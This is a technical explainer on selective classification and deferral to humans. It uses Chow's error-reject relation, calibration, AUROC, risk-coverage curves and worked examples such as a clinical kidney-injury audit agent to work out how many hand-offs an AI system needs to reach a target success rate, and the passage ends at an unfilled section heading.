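# How often an AI system must hand off to a human to reach a chosen success rate

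## What is handed off and how success is counted

An AI system can hand off a case to a person when its confidence is low. Handing off more cases raises the share that end correctly, provided that the system picks out cases it would have got wrong and the person does better on them. An organisation that demands a 99% success rate is therefore also choosing how many cases its staff must handle.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a language model that can search records and run calculations over many steps, to audit patient files. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such audit, which checks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail), find the time of the scan, follow the later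 readings, check for long-term dialysis, and apply the standard clinical definition of injury. It then writes a verdict, cites the entries it relied on, and gives a confidence score as a percentage. The hospital accepts any verdict that scores at or above a set threshold, say 85%, and sends the rest to a clinician.

Sending a record to the clinician is called a hand-off, or deferral in the machine learning literature. Coverage is the share of records that the agent settles without a clinician, and the hand-off rate is one minus coverage (called the help rate in robotics papers). Selective accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among the records the agent settled alone. The review success rate is the probability that a handed-off record ends correctly after the clinician has dealt with it. The system success rate is the share of all records that end correctly, whoever finished them, and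 the target success rate is the system success rate that the hospital demands in advance.

### The formula and a worked example

These quantities fit together in one line:

system success rate = coverage × selective accuracy + hand-off rate × review success rate

For example, a model might get 900 of 1,000 cases right on its own. If it hands off the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors, it keeps 800 cases with 40 errors. It gets the other 760 right, so selective accuracy is 95%. If the human resolves every handed-off case correctly, 960 of the 1,000 cases are right and system success is 96%. If the human is right 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 handed-off cases are right and system success is 94%.

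Much of the gain comes from choosing the right 200. Cases drawn at random would contain about 20 errors, and then a human who is right 90% of the time adds nothing at all:

| Cases handed off | Human always right | Human right on 90% | Human right on 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 200 lowest-scoring (60 errors) | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 200 at random (20 errors) | 92% | 90% | 86% |

The last column shows where handing off stops helping. Among the 200 lowest-scoring cases, the model is right 140 times, or 70%. The gain from handing these cases to a human is the hand-off rate times the difference between the human's success rate and 70%. With a human who is right 90% of the time, that is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.04, or four points above the 90% the model reaches alone. If the human were right less than 70% of the time on these cases, the system would do worse than the model alone.

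System success is a weighted average of selective accuracy and the review success rate, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. If the human is right 90% of the time, a 97% target requires a selective accuracy of at least 97%, and each extra hand-off made to reach that accuracy increases the weight on the human's 90%.

The review success rate is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A clinician who is right on 90% of ordinary records may do worse on the difficult ones an agent hands off, and moving the threshold changes which records the clinician reviews. Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about their own formula, and they had to assume a rate in their clinical-audit study.

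The gain from a handoff depends on both the human's answer and the answer the model would have given on the same case, so data on the human alone are not enough to measure it. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) distinguish two situations in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. An online platform can run its moderation model on every post, including those sent to a human moderator, and compare the two answers directly. A hospital where doctors see some patients and a model diagnoses the others has only one answer per patient. It can compare the doctors with the model only near the threshold for handing off, and only by assuming that patients just above and just below it are similar.

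All of this depends on what counts as correct. In the audit, a hospital might require only the right verdict, or it might also require that the agent's investigation have no disqualifying defect. The stricter rule can lower selective accuracy even if the agent and the threshold stay the same.

### Abstaining and handing off

The idea began with character recognition in the 1950s. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) described a reading machine that could reject a character instead of guessing, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

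Much of the research since then doesn't cover what happens to a case after the system rejects it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) define a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) that returns either a label or "don't know", and they judge it by its coverage and its error rate on the labels it returns. A case on which a system abstains in this way has no outcome and isn't counted as a success or failure, whereas a handed-off case is counted, with someone else's answer treated as the system's.

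Whether a system learns to abstain or to defer changes which cases it should hand off. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) penalise a system that learns to abstain by a fixed amount for each case it declines, so it declines the cases where it is least sure. A system that learns to defer is penalised for the human's mistakes, which vary from case to case. They prove that the two objectives coincide when the human's expected error is the same on every case, as it is for a perfect human. The objectives differ in their example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the rare tumours that lack pigment. If the doctor does even worse on those tumours, the model should answer even when it is unsure.

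In the audit, "the record does not settle this" can be the right answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplies the audit cases, allows four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, and indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. If an agent returns "indeterminate" with 95% confidence, the hospital would accept that verdict without review, so the case is not handed off. The verdict counts as a success if it matches the reference verdict.

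### Steps and tasks

The audit agent finishes a record before anyone decides whether to hand it off, so each hand-off covers a whole record. Robots and many software agents ask for help partway through, so they can hand off a single step and do the rest of the task themselves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are several bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The robot asks which bowl to use and then carries on by itself.

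A help rate per step can be very different from a help rate per task. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 tasks of ten steps each and asks for help on 5% of the steps, which makes 500 questions. A human could be involved in as few as 50 tasks (5%) if the questions are concentrated in the same tasks, or in as many as 500 (50%) if no task has more than one question. The unit also matters for success rates. Ren and colleagues set their target for the whole task, although the robot applies its threshold at each step. The same percentage per step would be a much weaker guarantee.

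The timing of the hand-off also affects measurement. If the agent hands off after finishing a run, an evaluator can save the runs once and recompute every rate for any threshold. If it hands off midway, the human's answer changes what the agent does next, so the evaluator needs new runs or a simulation for each new threshold.

### Calibration and ranking

The number of errors a threshold catches depends on the confidence score, which can be good in two easily confused senses.

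A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of being right, so that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Current models can achieve a low error. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.0% for a model that chooses among listed answers, compared with 4.1% to 8.0% for five competitors.

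The AUROC measures ranking quality, which depends only on the order of the scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Either property can occur without the other. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that scores every answer with its average accuracy. In the 1,000-case example, every case would get a score of 0.9. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers are right, but useless for choosing which cases to hand off, because any threshold hands off either all of them or none. Conversely, a model could score all its right answers 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.98. It would be badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a threshold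 between the two scores would hand off every wrong answer.

Nearly flat confidence scores occur in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training a language model to express confidence. Both reached similarly low calibration error in most cases, but one had a worse AUROC with few labelled examples, apparently because its scores stayed near the model's average accuracy.

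To decide which cases to hand off, a confidence score only needs to rank them by how likely the model is to be correct, and Geifman and El-Yaniv require nothing more of it. This limits how much temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, can help. The method divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can in principle reorder the cases but rarely does, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). In the image-classification experiments of *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling lowered the calibration error but did not bring the model closer to ideal selection. Combining several separately trained networks improved both because it changed the order. Calibration still matters when an operator has no labelled cases for setting the threshold and must treat the scores as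 actual probabilities of being correct.

Some errors escape human review because the confidence score carries no information about them. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguous cases, where the input does not determine the answer or the model fits the pattern badly, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence can reveal ambiguity but generally not novelty, so the model may give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence to a patient whose condition was absent from the training data, and the case would not be handed off.

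Errors must be corrected as well as found. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of software that judges whether a text is favourable to a named person or organisation, examines separately whether acting on the selected cases improves the final decisions. Its scores had an AUROC, a measure of how well they rank errors ahead of correct decisions, between 0.66 and 0.82 on all but one very small data set. How many errors are then corrected depends on the review success rate of the person or system that takes over the cases.

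### The risk-coverage curve

The trade-off is usually plotted as a risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the cases the system keeps, or one minus selective accuracy. Each threshold gives one point. In the 1,000-case example, the curve passes through 10% risk at full coverage and 5% risk at 80% coverage. A random ranking would give a flat line at 10%, while a perfect ranking would give zero risk up to 90% coverage, then rise to 10% at full coverage. An agent that states its confidence in only a few round numbers allows few thresholds, so its curve has few usable points.

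Geifman and El-Yaniv measured error rates at different levels of coverage, the share of images labelled, for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Of the labels it gave, 4.9% were wrong at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90% and 0.9% at 79%. To cut its error rate from 4.9% to 0.9%, the network had to decline 21% of the images instead of 4%.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to use the curve. An operator can fix the tolerable risk and look for the highest coverage within that limit, or fix the coverage, perhaps because staff can review only so many cases a day, and look for the lowest risk. Someone who starts from a target success rate is using the first method. Many papers plot the same trade-off as accuracy against the rejection rate, which Hendrickx and colleagues call an accuracy-reject curve.

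The curve does not include the human's errors, but they are easy to add. If the human makes no errors, the system fails only when it keeps a wrong answer, so its failure rate is coverage times risk, which is the area of the rectangle between the axes and the point on the curve. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. A human who errs on 10% of the hand-offs adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so the total failure rate is 6%, which matches the 94% success rate found earlier.

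### "Coverage" in conformal prediction

Several methods for meeting a target come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that return a set of possible answers instead of a single one. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the probability that the set contains the right answer, not the share of cases the system settles alone, and one can rise while the other falls. For example, if a method always returned every possible answer, its conformal coverage would be 100%, but a system that asked for help whenever the set had more than one answer would settle no cases alone.

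Ren and colleagues use that rule for their robots. Suppose the sets contain the right option in 950 of 1,000 cases and have a single entry in 400. The conformal coverage is 95%. The robot acts alone in 400 cases, so coverage on the risk-coverage curve is 40% and the hand-off rate is 60%. If the human always picks the right option when it is in the set, and the task fails when it is not, 950 cases end correctly. Conformal coverage therefore corresponds to the system's success rate when the human's help is accurate.

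It does not determine selective accuracy. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the basic guarantee is an average over all cases, and that coverage may be far lower among cases selected for some feature, such as having a short list of possible answers. If all 50 misses in the example fell among the 400 cases with single-entry sets, which the robot handled alone, it would be right on only 350 of them, or 87.5%.

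## Theory: how many hand-offs it takes to prevent one error

If a system hands off its least certain cases first, its first few hand-offs prevent the most errors per hand-off. As the target success rate approaches 100%, it has to hand off cases it would probably have got right, so each further error takes more hand-offs to prevent. Chow calculated how many in his 1970 paper on error and rejection (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). His result holds for any kind of data, as long as the system knows its chance of being wrong on each case.

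### Chow's relation

Suppose the system hands off every case where its chance of error exceeds t. The confidence threshold is then 1 − t, so if t is 5%, the system keeps only answers that are at least 95% likely to be right. Let R be the hand-off rate and E the share of all cases that the system keeps and gets wrong. If the human is always right, E is also the failure rate of the whole system.

Now lower t by a small amount, Δt.

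1. The system starts handing off the cases whose chance of error lies between t − Δt and t. Let ΔR be their share of all cases.
2. If the system had kept them, they would have added at least (t − Δt) × ΔR and at most t × ΔR to its error rate.
3. E therefore falls by an amount between those two figures. As Δt shrinks towards zero, both figures approach t × ΔR.

Chow writes the result as a slope:

dE/dR = −t

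Preventing one more error therefore takes 1/t additional hand-offs. At t = 20%, it takes five, and the model would have got four of those five tasks right. At t = 1%, it takes 100, and the model would have got 99 right.

Preventing each further error takes more hand-offs than the last, because t falls as R grows. A model that chooses the likelier of two answers is right at least half the time, so t cannot exceed 50%, and preventing even the first error takes at least two hand-offs. With n possible answers, t cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, so preventing an error always takes more than one hand-off. Chow thought the relation matched engineers' experience that "excessive rejection is generally required to reduce residual errors".

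Adding up the slopes gives E, the integral of t over the cases the system keeps. If the system keeps 600 cases with an average error chance of 2%, it should make about 12 errors. Chow saw that an operator can therefore calculate the error rate from the hand-off rates at different thresholds, without paying anyone to check the answers.

That shortcut and Chow's rule itself both work only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a diagnostic model reports 95% confidence on many cases, but is right only 80% of the time when the diagnosis is a rare disease. Near a 95% threshold, preventing one error takes five hand-offs among the rare diagnoses and 20 among the others.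 A stricter threshold for the rare disease and a looser one for the rest would prevent more errors with the same number of hand-offs.

Setting t = 1% guarantees a success rate of at least 99% with a perfect human, because every kept case then has an error chance of at most 1%. But most kept cases are safer than the worst one, so t can usually be set higher than the tolerated failure rate. Chow also derives t from how bad an error is relative to a hand-off, but an operator who starts from a target success rate can lower t until E reaches the tolerated level.

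### Perfect and random ranking

Chow's relation gives how many more hand-offs it takes to prevent the next error. The total number of hand-offs depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Let e be the model's error rate and ε the failure rate the operator tolerates, and assume the human is always right.

If every wrong answer scores below every right one, each hand-off removes an error. The system needs a hand-off rate of only

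e − ε

and a model that is 90% accurate reaches a 99% target by handing off 9% of cases.

If the scores carry no information, the kept cases contain errors at the same rate e as before. The system's failure rate is then (1 − R) × e, and setting this equal to ε gives a hand-off rate of

1 − ε/e

which is 90% for the same model and target. To remove nine tenths of the errors, the system has to remove nine tenths of everything. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out how flattering random selection can look in evaluations of language models. A model that withholds answers at random lowers its rate of wrong answers without making any single decision better.

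Perfect ranking is an odd ideal for yes-or-no questions, because a model that could identify its wrong answers could switch them instead of handing off to a human. By Chow's relation, a model choosing between two answers, with accurate probabilities for each, prevents at most half an error per hand-off. It therefore needs a hand-off rate of at least 2 × (e − ε), or 18% in this example.

Both limits are higher if the human makes mistakes. If the human gets a share r of the handed-off cases right, perfect ranking requires a hand-off rate of (e − ε)/r. At r = 90%, the 90% accurate model must hand off all of its errors, which are 10% of cases, to reach a combined accuracy of 99%, and no higher accuracy is possible. With random ranking, combined accuracy stays at 90% however many cases the model hands off.

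### A worked example between the limits

A simple statistical model covers the cases between 9% and 90%. Suppose the scores of wrong answers follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of right answers follow the same curve shifted up by d. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any particular system.

The AUROC fixes the distance between the curves. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, the AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), so an AUROC of 0.90 means d = 1.81. For a 90% accurate model and a 99% target, the calculation then runs as follows:

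1. The operator can tolerate errors on 1% of cases and the model makes errors on 10%, so one wrong answer in ten may score above the threshold. The top tenth of the wrong-answer curve begins at 1.28, which becomes the threshold.
2. The right-answer curve has its mean at 1.81, so the threshold lies 0.53 below that mean. About 30% of right answers score lower.
3. The system hands off nine tenths of the wrong answers (9% of all cases) and 30% of the right ones (27% of all cases), which makes 36%.

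In general, the hand-off rate is

(e − ε) + (1 − e) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε/e) − d)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The first term is the requirement under perfect ranking. The second is the share of right answers that go to the human along with the wrong ones.

| AUROC | 90% accurate model, 99% target | 90% accurate model, 99.9% target | 99% accurate model, 99.9% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (random) | 90% | 99% | 90% |
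| 0.68 | 75% | 96% | 73% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 88% | 54% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 73% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 55% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 25% | 3% |
| 1 (perfect) | 9% | 9.9% | 0.9% |

With an AUROC of 0.90, the 90% accurate model needs four times as many hand-offs to reach a 99% target as it would with perfect ranking, and seven times as many to reach 99.9%.

The 0.90 row also shows the pattern Chow described, in which each further error takes more hand-offs to prevent. Out of 1,000 cases, the model's first 358 hand-offs prevent 90 errors, or about one error for every four hand-offs. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 368 hand-offs and prevents nine more errors, or one for about every 41 hand-offs. These are averages. Preventing one more error takes about 19 hand-offs when the system reaches 99% and about 119 when it reaches 99.9%.

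At a 99% target, preventing one more error takes 19 more hand-offs, which corresponds to t = 5.3%. This system therefore meets the target by handing off every case with more than a 5.3% chance of error. An operator who confused t with the tolerated failure rate and set it to 1% would hand off 69% of cases instead of 36%, and the success rate would be 99.87%, well above the target.

The result also depends on whether the target covers all cases or only the ones the system keeps. A limit on errors among the kept cases, as in the "bounded-improvement" model of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is harder to meet because the cases the human resolves don't count toward it. If 99% of the kept answers must be right, the same system hands off 48% of cases. With random ranking, it could never meet this target, since its accuracy on the kept cases would stay at 90%.

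#### The shape of the curves

AUROC alone does not determine the hand-off rate. Consider two other 90% accurate models, each with an AUROC of exactly 0.90:

- The first model gives low scores to 80 of its 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The other 20 are overconfident errors, which score just like right answers. It hands off the 80, and then has to hand off half of the remaining 920 cases to catch 10 of the 20 hidden errors. Its hand-off rate for a 99% target is 54%, and for 99.9% it is 95%.
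- The second model is sure of 720 of its 900 right answers, and none of its errors score as high. The other 180 right answers have the same spread of scores as the 100 errors. It can find 90 errors by handing off 90% of these 280 cases. Its hand-off rate is 25% for a 99% target and 28% for 99.9%.

For a target close to 100%, the number of hand-offs depends mostly on how many errors have high scores. An operator comparing two systems therefore needs the risk-coverage curve near the target, because a single number that averages over all thresholds can mislead. The choice of average matters too. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes an average that counts undetected errors as a share of all cases, which is the system's failure rate if the human makes no mistakes. Switching to this average substantially changed the ranking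 of confidence scores on five of the paper's six data sets.

Changing only the score can greatly reduce how often a real model must hand off. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares ways of scoring the answers of Qwen-7B, a small language model, to school science questions. With at most 10% of the kept answers wrong, the model could keep only 0.9% of its answers using a score based on the average likelihood of their words, but 46.3% when it checked its own answers in a second step. The hand-off rate would fall from 99% to 54%. The gain was smaller on a test built around common misconceptions. When the model kept 80% of its answers, self-checking lowered the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but a score based on the summed likelihood of the words lowered it to 37.5%.

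### The selective classification gap

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot study why real models fall short of perfect ranking. They start from the curve perfect ranking would give, which they call the perfect-ordering upper bound. On this curve, selective accuracy is 100% until coverage exceeds the model's accuracy, and then equals the model's accuracy divided by coverage.

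The selective classification gap is the difference between this bound and the model's selective accuracy at the same coverage. A small gap can mean many more hand-offs. In the worked example with an AUROC of 0.90, the model reaches its 99% target at 64% coverage, where its selective accuracy is 98.4%. That is only 1.6 points below the bound, but the model hands off 36% of cases when perfect ranking would require 9%.

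Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

| Source | How it arises | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the answer | No change to the model |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to learn the best rule | A larger or better pre-trained model |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers score above right ones | A score that uses more information, or several models combined |
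| Statistical noise | The test set is finite | More labelled cases; the error shrinks with the square root of their number |
| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best fit, or new cases differ from the training data | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

Rabanser and Papernot state as a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of the first four terms, and add the fifth to cover practical imperfections. But their formula for approximation error needs a correction. Suppose "yes" is the right answer with a probability of 40% on every case, and the model always answers "yes". Its accuracy is 40%. At 40% coverage the upper bound on accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 60 points. The best rule always answers "no" and is wrong 40% of the time, so Bayes noise accounts for 40 points. The ranking error is zero because all the cases are alike. The remaining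 20 points must be approximation error, but the formula gives zero because it compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of "yes", and both are 40%. Comparing the model's chance of being right with the best rule's, which is 60%, gives the missing 20 points. Even with this correction the terms overlap, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge, so the terms work better as a checklist of causes than as shares of the gap.

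#### Experiments on the sources

Rabanser and Papernot began with an artificial task, separating two crescent-shaped clouds of points, so that they could vary one source of the gap at a time. The gap widened when the clouds overlapped more and narrowed when a small neural network replaced a simple linear model. The pattern was the same for photographs. Larger networks came closer to the bound on two image sets, one of 100 object categories and one of 196 types of car. The gap was widest for images on which human labellers disagreed most.

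They then tested networks on data unlike their training data. On photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression, the gap grew with the severity of the damage. It also grew when a network trained to detect cancer in tissue images was tested on images from a different hospital. A threshold that meets its target on the old data can miss it on new data because the network makes more of its errors with high confidence.

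Rescaling the scores barely reduces the number of hand-offs needed to prevent one error. If an operator squares every score, the cases stay in the same order. If the operator also squares the threshold to keep the share of hand-offs the same, the system hands off exactly the same cases as before.

Temperature scaling is a slight exception because it can change the order. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs and three possible answers. The model is 57.6% confident on the first input and 51.2% on the second. Dividing the raw outputs by three changes these figures to 41.1% and 42.8%, which reverses the order. They argue that such swaps are rare because any two inputs trade places only at isolated temperatures. That argument is incomplete, since a pair can stay swapped at every higher temperature. The image experiments described earlier are better evidence that the effect on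 the gap is small.

Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few groups and gives every score in a group the same value. This can improve calibration, but the system can no longer rank the cases within a group by risk.

They also tested whether the confidence score had missed any information by training a small second network to predict the first network's mistakes from its internal features. On an easy set of photographs with ten categories, the second network added almost nothing to the ordinary confidence score. On the two harder sets, it beat the ordinary score by a growing margin as training went on, with or without temperature scaling. It added little to the combined score of five separately trained networks. Part of the ranking error is therefore avoidable, since the model may already contain evidence that an answer is wrong.

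### Ambiguity that no model can resolve

Bayes noise differs from the other four sources because it comes from the input. In the clinical audit, a patient's record might not show whether she was already on dialysis before the scan. If the reference verdict depends on that fact, every model will sometimes be wrong, because even a better model cannot recover information missing from the record.

The number of hand-offs this requires depends on how the ambiguity is spread. Imagine two tasks on which the best possible model is 98% accurate:

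- In the first task, 4% of cases have two equally likely answers and the rest are certain. The model knows which are which, so each prevented error costs two hand-offs. It reaches 99% by handing off 2% of cases and 99.9% by handing off 3.8%.
- In the second task, every case has a 2% chance of an unpredictable outcome. No case is riskier than any other, and each prevented error costs 50 hand-offs. The model has to hand off 50% of cases to reach 99% and 95% to reach 99.9%.

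Chow works through a task between these extremes, in which a model must tell apart two equally common classes using one measurement. The measurement is normally distributed in each class, with the same spread but different means. The best rule picks the class with the nearer mean and hands off cases close to the midpoint. If the classes overlap so much that the model would be 90% accurate without hand-offs, Chow's formulas give a hand-off rate of about 40% for a 99% target and 70% for 99.9%. Even though this model is optimal and its estimated chance of error is exact for every case, its AUROC for separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones is only about 0.86.

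Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of ambiguity on Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They sorted the questions by how well humans and language models agreed on the answers. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.107 on the full test, 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. Disagreement can mean that a question is ambiguous or merely hard, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference a better model could remove.

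Ambiguity also makes the assumption of a perfect human less plausible. A clinician who reads the same incomplete record faces the same uncertainty as the model. A hand-off helps if the human has information that the model lacks or can get it, for example by asking the ward about dialysis. The robot's question about the bowls works because the user knows which bowl he meant.

### Stronger models

As models improve, they need fewer hand-offs to reach a fixed target, and eventually none. In the worked example with an AUROC of 0.90 and a 99% target, a model that is 90% accurate must hand off 36% of cases, compared with 20% at 95% accuracy, 4% at 98%, and none at 99%.

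Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove a limit that points the same way. Suppose a model has an overall error rate of e and hands off every case with an error chance above t. Each handed-off case would have been wrong with a probability of at least t, so together these cases account for at least t × R of the model's errors. That cannot exceed e, and therefore

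R ≤ e/t

At t = 5%, a model with a 1% error rate can hand off at most 20% of cases. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, the limit falls to 2%. Like Chow's relation, this limit assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate.

If the target rises along with the model's accuracy, however, the hand-off rate may fall only a little. The last column of the table describes a 99% accurate model whose operator wants 99.9%. With an AUROC of 0.90, it hands off 30% of cases, compared with the 36% that a 90% accurate model needs to reach 99%. Both operators want to eliminate nine errors in ten, and the hand-off rate depends mostly on that proportion. Hellman and Raviv's limit does not help here either, because e/t stays the same when e and t both fall to a tenth of their former values.

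Whether an operator will raise the target depends on the application. A company sorting its own mail may be satisfied with a 99% success rate. A hospital that processes a million records a year would have 10,000 failures at that rate, and it might use any improvement in the model to reduce that number.

This pattern might not hold if stronger models' scores were also better at ranking cases by their chance of error. In Chow's two-class task, the ranking improves automatically as accuracy rises. When the classes are far enough apart for 99% accuracy, the remaining errors lie close to the midpoint, where the model's confidence is lowest. The AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.98, and the model reaches 99.9% by handing off 6% of cases.

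The Gemma results are less encouraging, because the larger model made fewer errors but was no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Between the 4-billion and the 12-billion-parameter versions, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 68.9% on a set of science questions and from 59.6% to 74.5% on the general-knowledge test. The average gap fell from 0.114 to 0.091 on the first and from 0.107 to 0.082 on the second, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. But a more accurate model has a smaller gap even when its scores are random. For a model with accuracy a, random scores produce an average gap of −a × ln(a). As a share of that value, the gap stayed at 35% on the science questions and went from 35% to 37% on the general-knowledge test.

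The comparison shows that a more accurate model does not always rank its errors better, so an operator has to measure both accuracy and ranking. These models are small by current standards, and the score was only the probability of the first word of the answer, so the results don't establish how well today's best agents rank their errors.

### Zero error without noise

The theory most favourable to automation comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They study when a system can guarantee no errors on the cases it keeps, and how many cases it can keep under that guarantee. They assume that the input always determines the answer and that the correct rule is among the candidates the system considers.

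El-Yaniv and Wiener's method keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples. Given a new case, the system answers only if all these rules give the same answer. The correct rule is always one of them, so an answer they all give cannot be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method with this guarantee can achieve higher coverage. Their method does not use a threshold on a confidence score.

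A simple case shows why coverage can approach 100%. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever a measurement exceeds some unknown cut-off. The system hands off only the cases that fall between the highest measurement labelled "no" and the lowest labelled "yes". With 1,000 examples spread evenly over the range, about 0.2% of new cases fall in that interval, and with 10,000 examples, about 0.02% do.

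For any finite set of candidate rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the hand-off rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. This is an exception to the pattern that each further error prevented takes more hand-offs, because when there is no noise, more data can bring the error rate to zero and the hand-off rate close to zero together.

The guarantee is hard to use for large models, though, because the bound on the hand-off rate grows in proportion to the number of candidate rules. The usual bound on a classifier's error grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is about 14 for a million candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which their bound is nearly exact, so a better proof could not remove the difference in general. A modern neural network has so many possible settings that the bound gives no useful limit on its hand-off rate.

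If the number of candidate rules is infinite, a system may be able to avoid errors only by handing off every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution of data where this happens to a system that separates two classes with a straight line or flat plane. But if the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions, the same kind of system can guarantee zero error and still decide a growing share of cases itself as it receives more examples. It can quickly choose whether to hand off a case by adding the case to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checking each time whether a line or plane could separate the classes. If one could both times, the system hands off the case.

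The result also fails when the input doesn't determine the answer. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the theory to noisy data, but with a weaker guarantee. A system can match the best candidate rule on the cases it keeps by abstaining on a region that shrinks as the training data grow. If an incomplete patient record leads that rule to the wrong answer, the system can give the same wrong answer, and more training examples will not correct it. The exact method is also too slow to run in practice, so the paper uses an approximation.

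## Theory: tasks of many steps, and systems that learn from the answers

So far each case has needed one decision. A longer task needs many, and one wrong decision can spoil the result. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

task success = pⁿ

For a 99% target on a task of 20 steps, the success rate per step, p, must be the twentieth root of 0.99, which is about 99.95%, or roughly one error in 2,000 steps. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes only about 82% of 20-step tasks correctly.

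Requests for help compound in the same way. A system that asks for help at 5% of its steps completes only 36% of 20-step tasks without asking (0.95²⁰), so it interrupts someone in the other 64%. To interrupt someone in only 5% of tasks, it could ask at no more than one step in 390.

Longer tasks therefore need a stricter threshold at each step, and the same rate of requests per step interrupts a larger share of tasks. If the model that gets 99% of its steps right has scores with the bell-curve shape and AUROC of 0.90 from the earlier worked example, it must hand off about 44% of its steps to a perfect human to reach 99.95% per step. That is nearly nine questions per task, and almost every task includes at least one. If the model instead finished each task and then handed off whole tasks, using a score with the same AUROC, it would send about 51% of them to the human. The human would do slightly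 more of the work but could leave the other half of the tasks alone.

### Errors that cluster and errors that get repaired

The 99.95% figure does not depend much on the steps failing independently. If each of 20 steps fails at most 0.05% of the time, at most 1% of tasks can contain a failure, however the failures are related. But the requirement may be stricter than necessary, because if all the errors fell in the same tasks, a 99% success rate per step would be enough.

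Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps, but all of them occur in the hardest tenth of tasks, where each step has a 10% chance of error. It finishes 91% of its tasks correctly, compared with 82% when the errors are spread evenly. If it could recognise the hard tasks at the start, handing off that tenth would remove every failure.

In results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, successes and failures cluster strongly by task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on GPT-5 repeatedly attempting tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Setting the threshold on whole sequences of actions, as Ren and colleagues do for their robots, removes the need to assume that steps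 fail independently.

Correcting errors later also lowers the success rate needed at each step. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right and later corrects half of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.95% right and corrects none. This works for a faulty line of code that a test will expose, but not for an email sent to the wrong patient.

### The constant-hazard model

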